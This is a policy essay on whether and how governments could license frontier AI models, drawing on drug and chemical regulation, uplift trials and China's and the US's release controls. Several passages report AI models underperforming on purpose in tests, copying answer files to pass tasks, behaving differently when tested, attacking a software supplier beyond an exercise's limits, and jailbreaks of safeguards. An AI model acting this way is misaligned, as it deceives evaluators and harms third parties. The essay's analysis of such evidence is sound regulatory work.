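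Frontier AI developers are relatively easy to identify because few companies can afford the training. The most expensive training run cost about $600,000 in 2017 and more than $100 million by 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. Carpenter and Ezell warn that cheaper training methods could bring in many smaller developers. They also point out that the company offering a model to the public may not have built it. That company may choose its own safeguards but lack the developer's expertise and inside knowledge, so a licence for the developer alone would not cover some decisions that affect safety.

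Measuring the risk is the hardest condition to meet. Drug regulators know that many medicines can damage the liver, have standard ways to measure the damage, and can estimate how often it leads to a transplant or death. AI regulators do not have a complete list of what could go wrong, let alone probabilities for each item. One of their main tools is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to stress tests in finance, which cover only scenarios that somebody has imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, such tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training might also lead an advanced AI model to behave better in tests than in use, which is not a problem with drugs.

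Drug regulators may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, without waiting to learn whether patients live longer. This kind of indirect measurement is called a surrogate endpoint, and researchers can later check how well it predicted survival. A capability evaluation of an AI model is also an indirect measurement, but regulators have far fewer real outcomes to check it against.

Drug trials are hard to hide, because the FDA registers the molecule, hospitals take part and outside statisticians often help to design the experiment. An AI developer can run tests in its own offices and report only the favourable results. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) studies regulators who receive only the favourable part of a company's evidence. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80 percent of the time, and the result varies independently each time the developer runs it. A developer that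 tests a dangerous model five times has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one clean result, and it can report only that one. Regulators could prevent this by making developers register each test before they run it, but they would also need staff to check that developers comply. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that AI developers face nothing similar.

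The health system also helps to enforce drug approval, because insurance generally pays only for listed drugs from recognised providers. AI has no such system, although the owners of large data centres could notice and report a big training run. Such reports would not stop a developer from using an unapproved model internally, which *Certified Safe* counts as non-compliance. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. With medicines, European countries instead moved towards stricter American standards. But an AI model that one country allows may do harm in every other country, so regulators would have less time to wait for the rules to converge.

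Drug regulation did not meet all these conditions at the start either. Under the US law of 1906, officials could inspect medicines and remove them only once they were on sale. *Certified Safe* recounts that in 1937 S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety and gave the FDA 60 days to object. Amendments in 1962 extended this period to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulators could likewise begin with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and learn from them. They acknowledge that this is a poor way to learn about the most severe risks, because society might not recover from the first disaster.

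### How much doubt is too much?

Good tests still leave some doubt, so a regulator needs to know how much doubt to accept. Suppose releasing a model brings society a benefit B if the model is safe and a loss L if it is dangerous, and refusing it brings neither. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected value of approval is (1 − p) × B − p × L. This is positive when p is below B/(B + L), so the regulator should approve below that limit and refuse above it.

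Suppose Heron, the fictional Larkfield model, would bring $5 billion of benefits if it is safe and $500 billion of losses if it is dangerous. The expected benefits of approval then exceed the expected losses only if the chance that Heron is dangerous is below 5/505, or about 1 percent. Before any tests, officials think a model of this kind has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. Their test gives a false alarm for 10 percent of safe models.

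Suppose that of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. If the test catches 80 percent of dangerous models, 10 dangerous models and 855 safe ones pass. A model that passes therefore has a 1.2 percent chance of being dangerous, and the regulator should refuse it. If the test catches 95 percent, only two or three dangerous models pass with the 855 safe ones. The chance falls to 0.3 percent, and the regulator should approve the model. Larkfield could submit the same clean result in both cases, so the right decision depends on what share of dangerous models the test catches.

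The table shows the share of dangerous models a test must catch for a clean result to justify approval, assuming the same benefit and false-alarm rate.

| Chance of danger before testing | Loss of $50 billion | Loss of $500 billion | Loss of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No test needed | 11% | 91% |
| 5% | No test needed | 83% | 98.3% |
| 20% | 64% | 96.4% | 99.6% |

In practice, nobody knows which row or column applies. Two officials who disagree about whether the initial chance of danger is 1 percent or 20 percent could read the same test report and reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake. The share of dangerous models that a test catches is also hard to measure, because testers would need many models already known to be dangerous.

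A second test can help. If two independent tests each catch 80 percent of dangerous models, only 2 of the 50 would pass both, along with about 770 of the safe ones. A model that passes both then has about a 0.3 percent chance of being dangerous, which is low enough to approve it. However, 19 percent of safe models would fail at least one test. The tests also have to err for different reasons. The FDA says that two drug trials of different designs may be more convincing than two identical ones because a hidden flaw is less likely to affect both. If two AI tests used the same questions, or if the testers made equally little effort to bring out a model's abilities, the second test would add much less.

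A weak test can help an AI developer win approval, because the developer has to show that a dangerous ability is absent. A drug company, by contrast, has to show that its product has an effect, so a trial too small to detect the effect hurts the company. Drug regulators do face the AI regulator's problem in trials designed to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. As the FDA notes, when the two drugs perform equally, either both worked or neither did. An AI regulator could guard against this problem by running each test on a model that researchers had deliberately trained in the dangerous skill. If the test failed to detect the skill in that model, it would be too weak to use.

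B and L should measure the difference this release makes. If customers can already buy a similar model, refusing Heron would prevent less harm and sacrifice less benefit. L should also not be the worst outcome anyone can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell warn against adopting the strictest response just because an exercise produced a terrible scenario, and say regulators should consider how people would respond to the danger. In the calculation above, exaggerating the loss tenfold would raise the share of dangerous models a test must catch from 83 percent to more than 98 percent.

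### When the harm is rare

The calculation so far treats a model as either dangerous or safe. Other harms come from failures that occur in only a fraction of uses, such as fatally wrong medical advice. To limit these failures, the regulator needs to know how often they occur, which may require a very large number of tests.

If each trial has a probability r of failure, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. A record of no failures rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any r for which that chance is below 5 percent. The highest r left is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If 1,500 people take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500, which would mean 2,000 cases among a million patients.

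The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND in which Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study, the fleet would need 225 years to show that the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers.

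Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show before release that self-driving cars are safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries. Paddock said in Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self Driving Cars* that even 10 million miles would not be enough to draw statistical conclusions. Under the 3/n rule, cars that drove that far without a death could still have a death rate almost 28 times that of human drivers.

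Testing for more common events takes less driving. Human drivers had about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so testers could show that a self-driving car matches that rate by running it for 1.6 million miles without a crash. But this would show little about deaths unless self-driving cars' crashes were about as likely to be fatal as human drivers' crashes.

Suppose Larkfield runs 10,000 test sessions with Heron and finds no serious failure. The true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. If customers then use Heron a billion times, there could be 300,000 serious failures. To show that the rate is no higher than one in a billion, Larkfield would need 3 billion clean sessions.

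A developer can run AI tests much faster than a fleet can drive test miles, so the number of tests required may be less of an obstacle. It is harder to meet the conditions of the 3/n rule, which applies only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testing ten thousand versions of the same question may add little information beyond the first few. Criminals also look for wording that makes a model fail and can then reuse it, so a low failure rate in ordinary sessions is weak evidence of how the model will respond to deliberate misuse.

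The 3/n rule gives only an upper limit, and Heron's true rate might be zero. To justify a smaller upper limit without billions of sessions, Larkfield would need evidence about why failures happen and what would stop them. For example, it could show that a separate filter blocks dangerous answers by testing it with requests designed to get past it. This is closer to aircraft certification, which inspired *Certified Safe*. An aircraft manufacturer has to meet specific requirements and run an experiment for each.

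### Two chemical laws

In chemical regulation, two governments have placed the burden of producing this evidence on different parties. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days in advance, but it did not have to test the chemical first. If the EPA took no action, the company could go ahead. Tens of thousands of chemicals already in use could stay on the market unless the EPA proved that they posed an unreasonable risk. Before the EPA could order a company to test a chemical, it usually needed evidence that the chemical might pose such a risk or that many people might be exposed to it.

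The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how heavy this burden was. After ten years of work, the agency issued a rule in 1989 to phase out most asbestos products, but a federal appeals court struck down most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The law required the EPA to choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection. The court ruled that the agency had not properly considered measures short of a ban, or done enough to assess the dangers of the products that would replace asbestos. The EPA had to justify its chosen remedy as well as prove the danger. It did not ban another existing chemical under that part of the law for more than 25 years.

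Congress changed the law in 2016. The EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome measure. It must judge whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs, although it still considers them when deciding how to address the risk. It can order tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous. It must also make a finding about each new chemical before a company can start making it, so a company can no longer go ahead just because the EPA hasn't objected. In 2024 the EPA used the amended law to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the United States.

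The European Union's REACH regulation, adopted in 2006, is based on the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information about its properties and uses. The required information increases at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. For most substances, the company can sell once its file is complete, without needing the agency's approval. To restrict a substance, authorities still have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk.

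REACH is stricter for certain substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer. Once the EU puts one on its authorisation list, companies need permission for each use. They must show either that they control the risk adequately, or that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

REACH requires companies to produce evidence about many substances, but to justify the use of only the most worrying ones. AI law could do the same. Every developer whose training run exceeded a certain size would have to submit tests, and only those whose models showed dangerous abilities would need permission to release them. Like the tonnage limits in REACH, the amount of computation would be a crude sign of which products deserve attention, but officials would use it only to decide who has to run the tests. A poor test would let a dangerous model avoid the approval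 stage, so officials would need the power to reject submissions with inadequate tests as well as those with missing ones.

### Should developers have to prove safety?

Malgieri and Pasquale would put both duties on the developers of high-risk AI, partly because developers often have far more money than the authorities that supervise them. Large companies can treat small fines as a cost of doing business, and a lawsuit may take years to set a standard while the damage continues. Malgieri and Pasquale also think that governments tend to favour innovation because jobs and growth are easier to count than the effects of discrimination or disinformation. A company that has to justify its product before sale cannot benefit in the same way from those harms being harder to count.

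Proponents of this standard admit that it may seem unworkable now that companies of all sizes use AI. They would start with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, for example by requiring proof of basic fairness and accuracy once a system affects more than a million people. They would not exempt small companies entirely, since a start-up could sell a harmful system for scoring students. Licence fees could pay for the regulators.

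The main objection is that such a rule blocks useful products when nobody can prove they are safe. Malladi shows that this happens when a regulator judges a decision by its worst possible result, because the regulator then approves a product only if it cannot possibly be worse than what people already have. A regulator who judges by the average result approves any product that is expected to be better. For example, even if self-driving cars were safer than human drivers, requiring statistical proof from test driving would keep them off the road for decades while people died in ordinary crashes. The FDA may accept more uncertainty about a drug's effectiveness when the illness is severe, because delaying or rejecting a drug that works also harms patients.

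This objection is weaker for the systems that Malgieri and Pasquale mainly have in mind. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can test its accuracy on past cases and compare the results for men and women, and it is reasonable to expect this before sale. The objection is stronger for frontier models, where the concern may be a rare disaster caused by a stranger's misuse. No developer could be certain that this would never happen, so a licensing system that required certainty would in practice be a ban.

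But a law can put the burden on the developer without demanding certainty. Drug companies bear the burden of proof, yet the FDA approves drugs with known and unknown side effects. A law could likewise require Larkfield to show that the chance of Heron being dangerous is below 1 percent. Whether Larkfield could show this would depend on how good the available tests were. If they were poor, the rule would at least give Larkfield a reason to pay for better ones. That is a considerable advantage over the US chemical law of 1976, which gave companies little reason to look for evidence that their chemicals were harmful.

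Regulators can also allow a limited release. In Malladi's model, a regulator expects critics to compare each decision with what would have been best in hindsight, and tries to minimize the largest possible error. If benefit and harm both grow in proportion to the size of the release, the best share of the market to allow is B/(B + L), the same expression as the approval limit. When the possible benefit and loss are equal, that share is half the market, which halves the worst error. For Heron it is about 1 percent, which reduces the worst error only from $5 billion to $4.95 billion, so a limited release is hardly better than a refusal. Harm from misuse may not even shrink in proportion to the release, because one user among the 1 percent could cause it.

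## Can today's capability tests and uplift trials support a licensing decision?

A regulator deciding whether to license an AI model would rely mainly on capability evaluations of the model and uplift trials with human participants. The regulator would need to know what these tests find and how often they would miss a dangerous model. Biology has the most evidence, because researchers have long worried that AI models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

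### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus used in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Neither group received training in laboratory techniques, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

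The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so. But the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. For example, 68.8 percent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

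Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in an unplanned analysis. It suggested that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have hindered the novices slightly or more than doubled their chances. The result also deserves less trust because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data.

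### What the trial could have detected

The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish, a gap that about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect. The tasks were much harder than expected, and when successes are rare, only a very large effect can be distinguished from chance.

A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂:

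n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 7.85 comes from the 80 percent chance of detection and the usual 5 percent significance level. With 76 people in each group and a success rate of 6.6 percent without AI, p₂ is about 22 percent. The trial was therefore likely to detect an effect only if AI more than tripled the success rate. The table shows the numbers needed to detect other effects.

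| Effect of AI on the success rate | Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 9.2% | About 1,640 |
| 2 times | 13.2% | About 320 |
| 3 times | 19.8% | About 100 |
| 4 times | 26.4% | About 50 |

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. Under the same approximation, this test lowers the detectable rate to about 20 percent and the number needed to detect a 1.4-fold effect to about 1,300. Either way, reliably detecting the effect they estimated would take thousands of novices. Their trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its senior authors, published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. The larger trial would cost about $41 million if the cost rose in proportion to the number of people. It would probably cost less, since much of the expense is fixed, but few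 regulators could order such a trial for every new model.

For a regulator, a trial's chance of detecting an effect is the share of dangerous models it would catch. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance for one that tripled them. Suppose officials think there is a 5 percent chance that Heron has the effect they fear, and that the trial gives a false alarm for 5 percent of harmless models. If the trial finds no significant difference, the chance that Heron has that effect falls to 3.4 percent for a doubling and 1.5 percent for a tripling. Both are above the limit of about 1 percent for approving Heron.

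### Why some trials find much more

Trials that novices can complete at a computer have found far larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Ten people without a science background did the written tasks, alternating between AI and no AI, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming.

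The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found an effect of similar size. With AI, non-experts in its study were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

In all these trials the comparison group had the internet but no AI, so differences between the tasks probably explain most of the gap. When the task is to answer a question or write a procedure, an AI model can do nearly all the work, and the novice only has to recognise a good answer. In a laboratory the novice also has to keep cells alive for weeks, and one mistake can ruin the experiment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, compares the results of Hong and Zhang and likewise suggests that AI may help much more with digital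 analysis than with physical work.

The word "uplift" obscures such differences. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because it doesn't specify the study design or the quantity estimated. Even two fourfold increases in the success rate may not be alike. If the rate rises from 1 to 4 percent, nearly everyone still fails, but if it rises from 20 to 80 percent, most people succeed.

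Other trials have tested whether AI helps people to plan attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial for Amazon in which 527 non-experts were asked to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some with only internet search. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers decided in advance to count an improvement only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people used the model to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to revise one.

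Only the radiological plans met this criterion. Amazon then trained the model to address the problem and updated its filters, and in a second round of tests the model no longer exceeded the limits. A licensing authority might require a similar process, in which the criterion is fixed beforehand and a model that fails is repaired and retested. But the researchers wrote the criterion themselves, and it made failure hard to establish. A model that greatly helped people to write new plans could pass if it did little for existing ones. Because nobody could carry out the plans, the grades are also only expert opinion about what would have happened.

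The UK institute also commissioned a trial of cyberattacks. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, divided 157 people into groups with and without AI. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the share of novices who succeeded by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with technical skills, but the effects on complete attacks were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI, so those tasks could not have revealed a moderate effect. Half of the people with AI also ran into refusals, so the trial partly measured the models as companies offer them. A regulator would also want to know what novices could do if the safety filters failed, which Hong and colleagues measured.

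At least one developer has concluded more from a small trial than it can show. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection tested whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the group was small, that one participant's result was an outlier and that the study was not statistically significant, yet it concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial was too small to rule out a difference between the models, and even a perfect comparison of two AI models would not show how much either adds to an internet search.

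### Old results and new models

METR notes that four new frontier models came out while Hong and colleagues were running their trial. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the trial took a team of four more than a year to organise and run. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then, a regulator could have used them to judge a new model only by making an assumption about how much models had improved since the trial.

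Evidence of danger carries over to later models better than evidence of safety. If novices can do something harmful with one model, they can probably do it with a more capable successor, unless the developer has added safeguards. But if they fail with one model, they may succeed with the next.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a good reason to expect this. With colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, they studied the laboratory notebooks and AI conversations from the 2025 trial. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and a way of joining them before doing any practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used fragments and a method that could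 have worked, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded.

Many of the novices therefore failed before their practical skill mattered, partly because the AI models often gave them wrong advice. The researchers found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right fragments and method, and 41 percent of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate may be too high, since those who got the first step right may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the five tasks. Only a new trial could show how much more the 2026 models help.

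Results can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because people learn to use it better. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of failing cells might have helped a model find the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that novices with AI scored 28 percent on a test of virology troubleshooting, while recent models alone scored 55 to 61 percent. Those novices could have roughly doubled their scores by accepting a good model's answers.

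METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check the quicker tests that developers run before every release. If a trial revealed a problem, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model already in use. METR limits this proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse, and to cases where the risk between trials is tolerable. The trials would therefore help a regulator review licences, but would be of little use in deciding whether a developer may publish a model for anyone to download.

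### When a developer cannot rule out the danger

Developers have acted without waiting for such trials. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Anthropic had run small trials in which its models helped novices with plans for acquiring such weapons, and Zhang and colleagues note that these trials contributed to its stricter safety classification of Claude Opus 4.

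OpenAI has reasoned in the same way about cyberattacks. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cyber capability in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026. In August, according to Reuters, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the next level, "Critical". It confirmed that level in *Path to Astra* in September. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full cyber abilities.

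Anthropic's findings in 2026 were more mixed. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training planned for a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, but no plan was fully workable. In June, its system card for Claude Mythos 5 stated that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

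A developer that adds safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger has accepted part of the burden of proof. But if it fails to prove safety, it only has to restrict the model, whereas under licensing it would have to keep the model off the market. Restrictions need much less evidence because they cost less. If a dangerous Heron would cause $500 billion of losses, and Larkfield could halve the chance of those losses with $50 million of safeguards, the safeguards would be worthwhile at any chance of danger above 0.02 percent. Refusing Heron a license would be worthwhile only above about 1 percent.

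A weak test can help a developer win a licence. Requiring safeguards until the developer can rule out dangerous abilities gives it a reason to find a better test, but only if someone checks whether the test was good enough. At present, each company decides for itself when it has ruled out a danger, and Reflection's report shows how easily a company can treat an inconclusive trial as reassuring.

A regulator should also be careful about inferring a dangerous ability from a "High" rating. A model may receive that rating because it showed such an ability or because the tests were too weak to rule one out. Models in both cases may need the same safeguards for now, but the rating is evidence of the ability only in the first case.

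### Where capability tests go wrong

Capability evaluations are much quicker than trials with people, but many are now too easy for AI models. When models scored worse than experts on biology tests, developers could use the scores to help rule out serious risks. Models now beat experts on most of those tests, as METR notes. Their high scores don't establish whether they pose a serious risk, because a model can answer exam questions well and still give poor guidance in the laboratory.

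METR has the same problem with its own tests. They measure a model's time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Larkfield's test with a hundred security holes could soon reach its limit too. The latest model found 50, about twice as many as the one before, so the next could find nearly all of them. The test could then not distinguish that model from a better one.

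Scores also depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose Heron completes 60 of 100 tasks, but in 15 of them it finds the answer file and copies it. Heron scores 60 percent if testers accept those results, 45 percent if they count them as failures, and 53 percent if they leave those tasks out. A regulator interested in whether Heron can do the work might prefer a lower figure, but finding the answer file may show an ability that the regulator should worry about.

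Some benchmarks contain errors. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4 percent had faulty checks that reject correct solutions, which makes models look less capable than they are. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which makes them look more capable than they are. Because these errors can push scores in either direction, a regulator can't simply add a safety margin.

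A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while doing well on others. Adding more test questions would not solve this, because the model could do badly on those too. Testers can train the model further on the skill to see whether a hidden ability appears. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, but only once people are using the model.

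Finally, testers may try the model without the added software its users will have. Such software can even provide help that the model alone would refuse, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. A low score may therefore reflect the limits of the test software as much as those of the model.

### What the tests do well

Many of these problems matter less when testers compare one model with another. If a fifth of the tasks are faulty, every model's score is lower, but a model that completes twice as many tasks as its predecessor has probably improved. Government testers are well placed to make such comparisons because they can give models from different companies the same tasks. AISI has tested more than 30 frontier models since November 2023 and publishes combined results as trends.

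Testing before release can show a regulator that a model is able to carry out a cyberattack and will sometimes do so without being asked. AISI found this when it tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, The Next Web reported in September 2026. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, Astra attacked a software supplier, which nobody had asked it to do and which was outside the limits of the exercise. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent. The tests did not measure how often this would happen in ordinary use, but a licensing authority could have used the results to require stronger controls.

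A regulator can also use a trend series to decide when to prepare. In 2025 AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. AISI has since shortened that estimate. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, but eightfold if it doubles every four. If the faster rate held, a regulator that used the slower one to set rules for next year's models could find those rules out of date within about six months.

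A trend is therefore better evidence about models in general than about the next one. It could justify hiring testers, writing harder tests or telling developers to have safeguards ready. METR recommends having safeguards ready because good filters can take months to build. A trend would be a weak reason to refuse to license a particular model, since officials could test that model directly.

### From ability to harm

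Capability tests provide stronger evidence when a model succeeds than when it fails. If Heron breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network, officials know that it can, and no later failure changes that. If it fails, the reason may be the task, the software around the model or the skill of the testers. Giving experts plenty of time and tools makes a negative result more convincing, but it can't prove that the model lacks the ability.

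Even a conclusive finding doesn't show how much harm will follow. When publishing AISI's results in December 2025, the UK government (2025) described them as "controlled tests, not real-world use". Harm also depends on how many people try to cause it, which no test of a model can measure. Suppose Heron raises a novice's chance of carrying out a biological attack from 1 to 1.4 percent. An uplift trial would give the same result whether five or 500 novices try each year, but there would be one extra attack every 50 years in the first case and two every year in the second.

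The historical record is of little help in estimating the risk of a biological attack. Successful attacks are extremely rare, and people who want to commit them seldom have the necessary skill, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. AI could weaken that protection by giving skill to people who already have the motive, and it might encourage some who would not otherwise have tried. Records from before AI could supply the skill may therefore underestimate the danger, but nobody can say by how much.

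A licensing authority could reasonably ask whether Heron has a specified dangerous ability, whether it is more capable than models already on sale, and whether skilled testers can get past its safeguards. Existing tests can often answer these questions, at least when the answer is yes. If a law required Larkfield to show that the chance of disaster was below 1 percent, none of these tests could provide that figure. Officials would have to combine the results with their own estimates of who might misuse the model and what else would stop them.

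## How much evidence have governments asked for when they control AI releases?

Capability tests can often show that an AI model has a specified dangerous ability, but not how likely a disaster is. Governments that control releases have handled this differently. China asks companies to show that their chatbots rarely give forbidden answers, and it sets pass marks. The United States had no comparable standard in June 2026, when officials made Anthropic withdraw two models. Members of Congress and Anthropic have since proposed rules for what officials would have to show before stopping a model.

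### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. If a service offered to the public could influence opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Although this is called filing, in practice it works as a form of licensing, because officials can send an application back and companies wait for acceptance before they launch. The Measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

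TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, set numerical requirements for the assessment, and the national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, builds on it. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including subversion of the state, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. The company must assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering all of these risks, put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and judge at least 90 percent of the answers acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, and it tests the model on at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of those it should answer, which prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

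Officials also put questions to the models directly. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that one company failed its first review without getting a clear explanation, then adjusted its model and passed several months later. A company therefore has to do more than meet the published pass marks.

These tests measure fairly precisely how often a service refuses the kinds of forbidden questions in the company's question bank. A service that refuses 285 of 300 just passes, and its true refusal rate for such questions is probably between 92 and 97 percent. If users asked a million of them a day, a service that refused 95 percent would answer 50,000. Even a service that refused all 300 could, by the 3/n rule, answer as many as one in 100. A government may tolerate that error rate for political content, where a single answer does little damage, but it would be far too high for instructions that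 could help someone make a virus. People who want a forbidden answer will also try wordings that aren't in the question bank.

The pass marks concern what a model will say, and meeting them shows little about what someone could do with it. Heron, the fictional Larkfield model, could answer every political question acceptably and still be able to break into a hospital's network. China's system shows that a regulator can license hundreds of AI services if it asks for evidence that companies can easily produce. It gives much less reason to think that licensing could control cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the tests hardly address them.

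### How the US government stopped Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Governments mostly use export controls to limit what companies send abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls against frontier models.

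The fullest account of the evidence is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, but it had received only "verbal evidence" of one. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

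In the weeks before release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of the model's cyber abilities. The company said it expected someone to find one eventually, and had never claimed that the safeguards were perfect.

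In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) adds that another company discovered the jailbreak and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier evaluations. He writes that the directive did not follow a systematic evaluation or a finding that Fable was riskier than other models.

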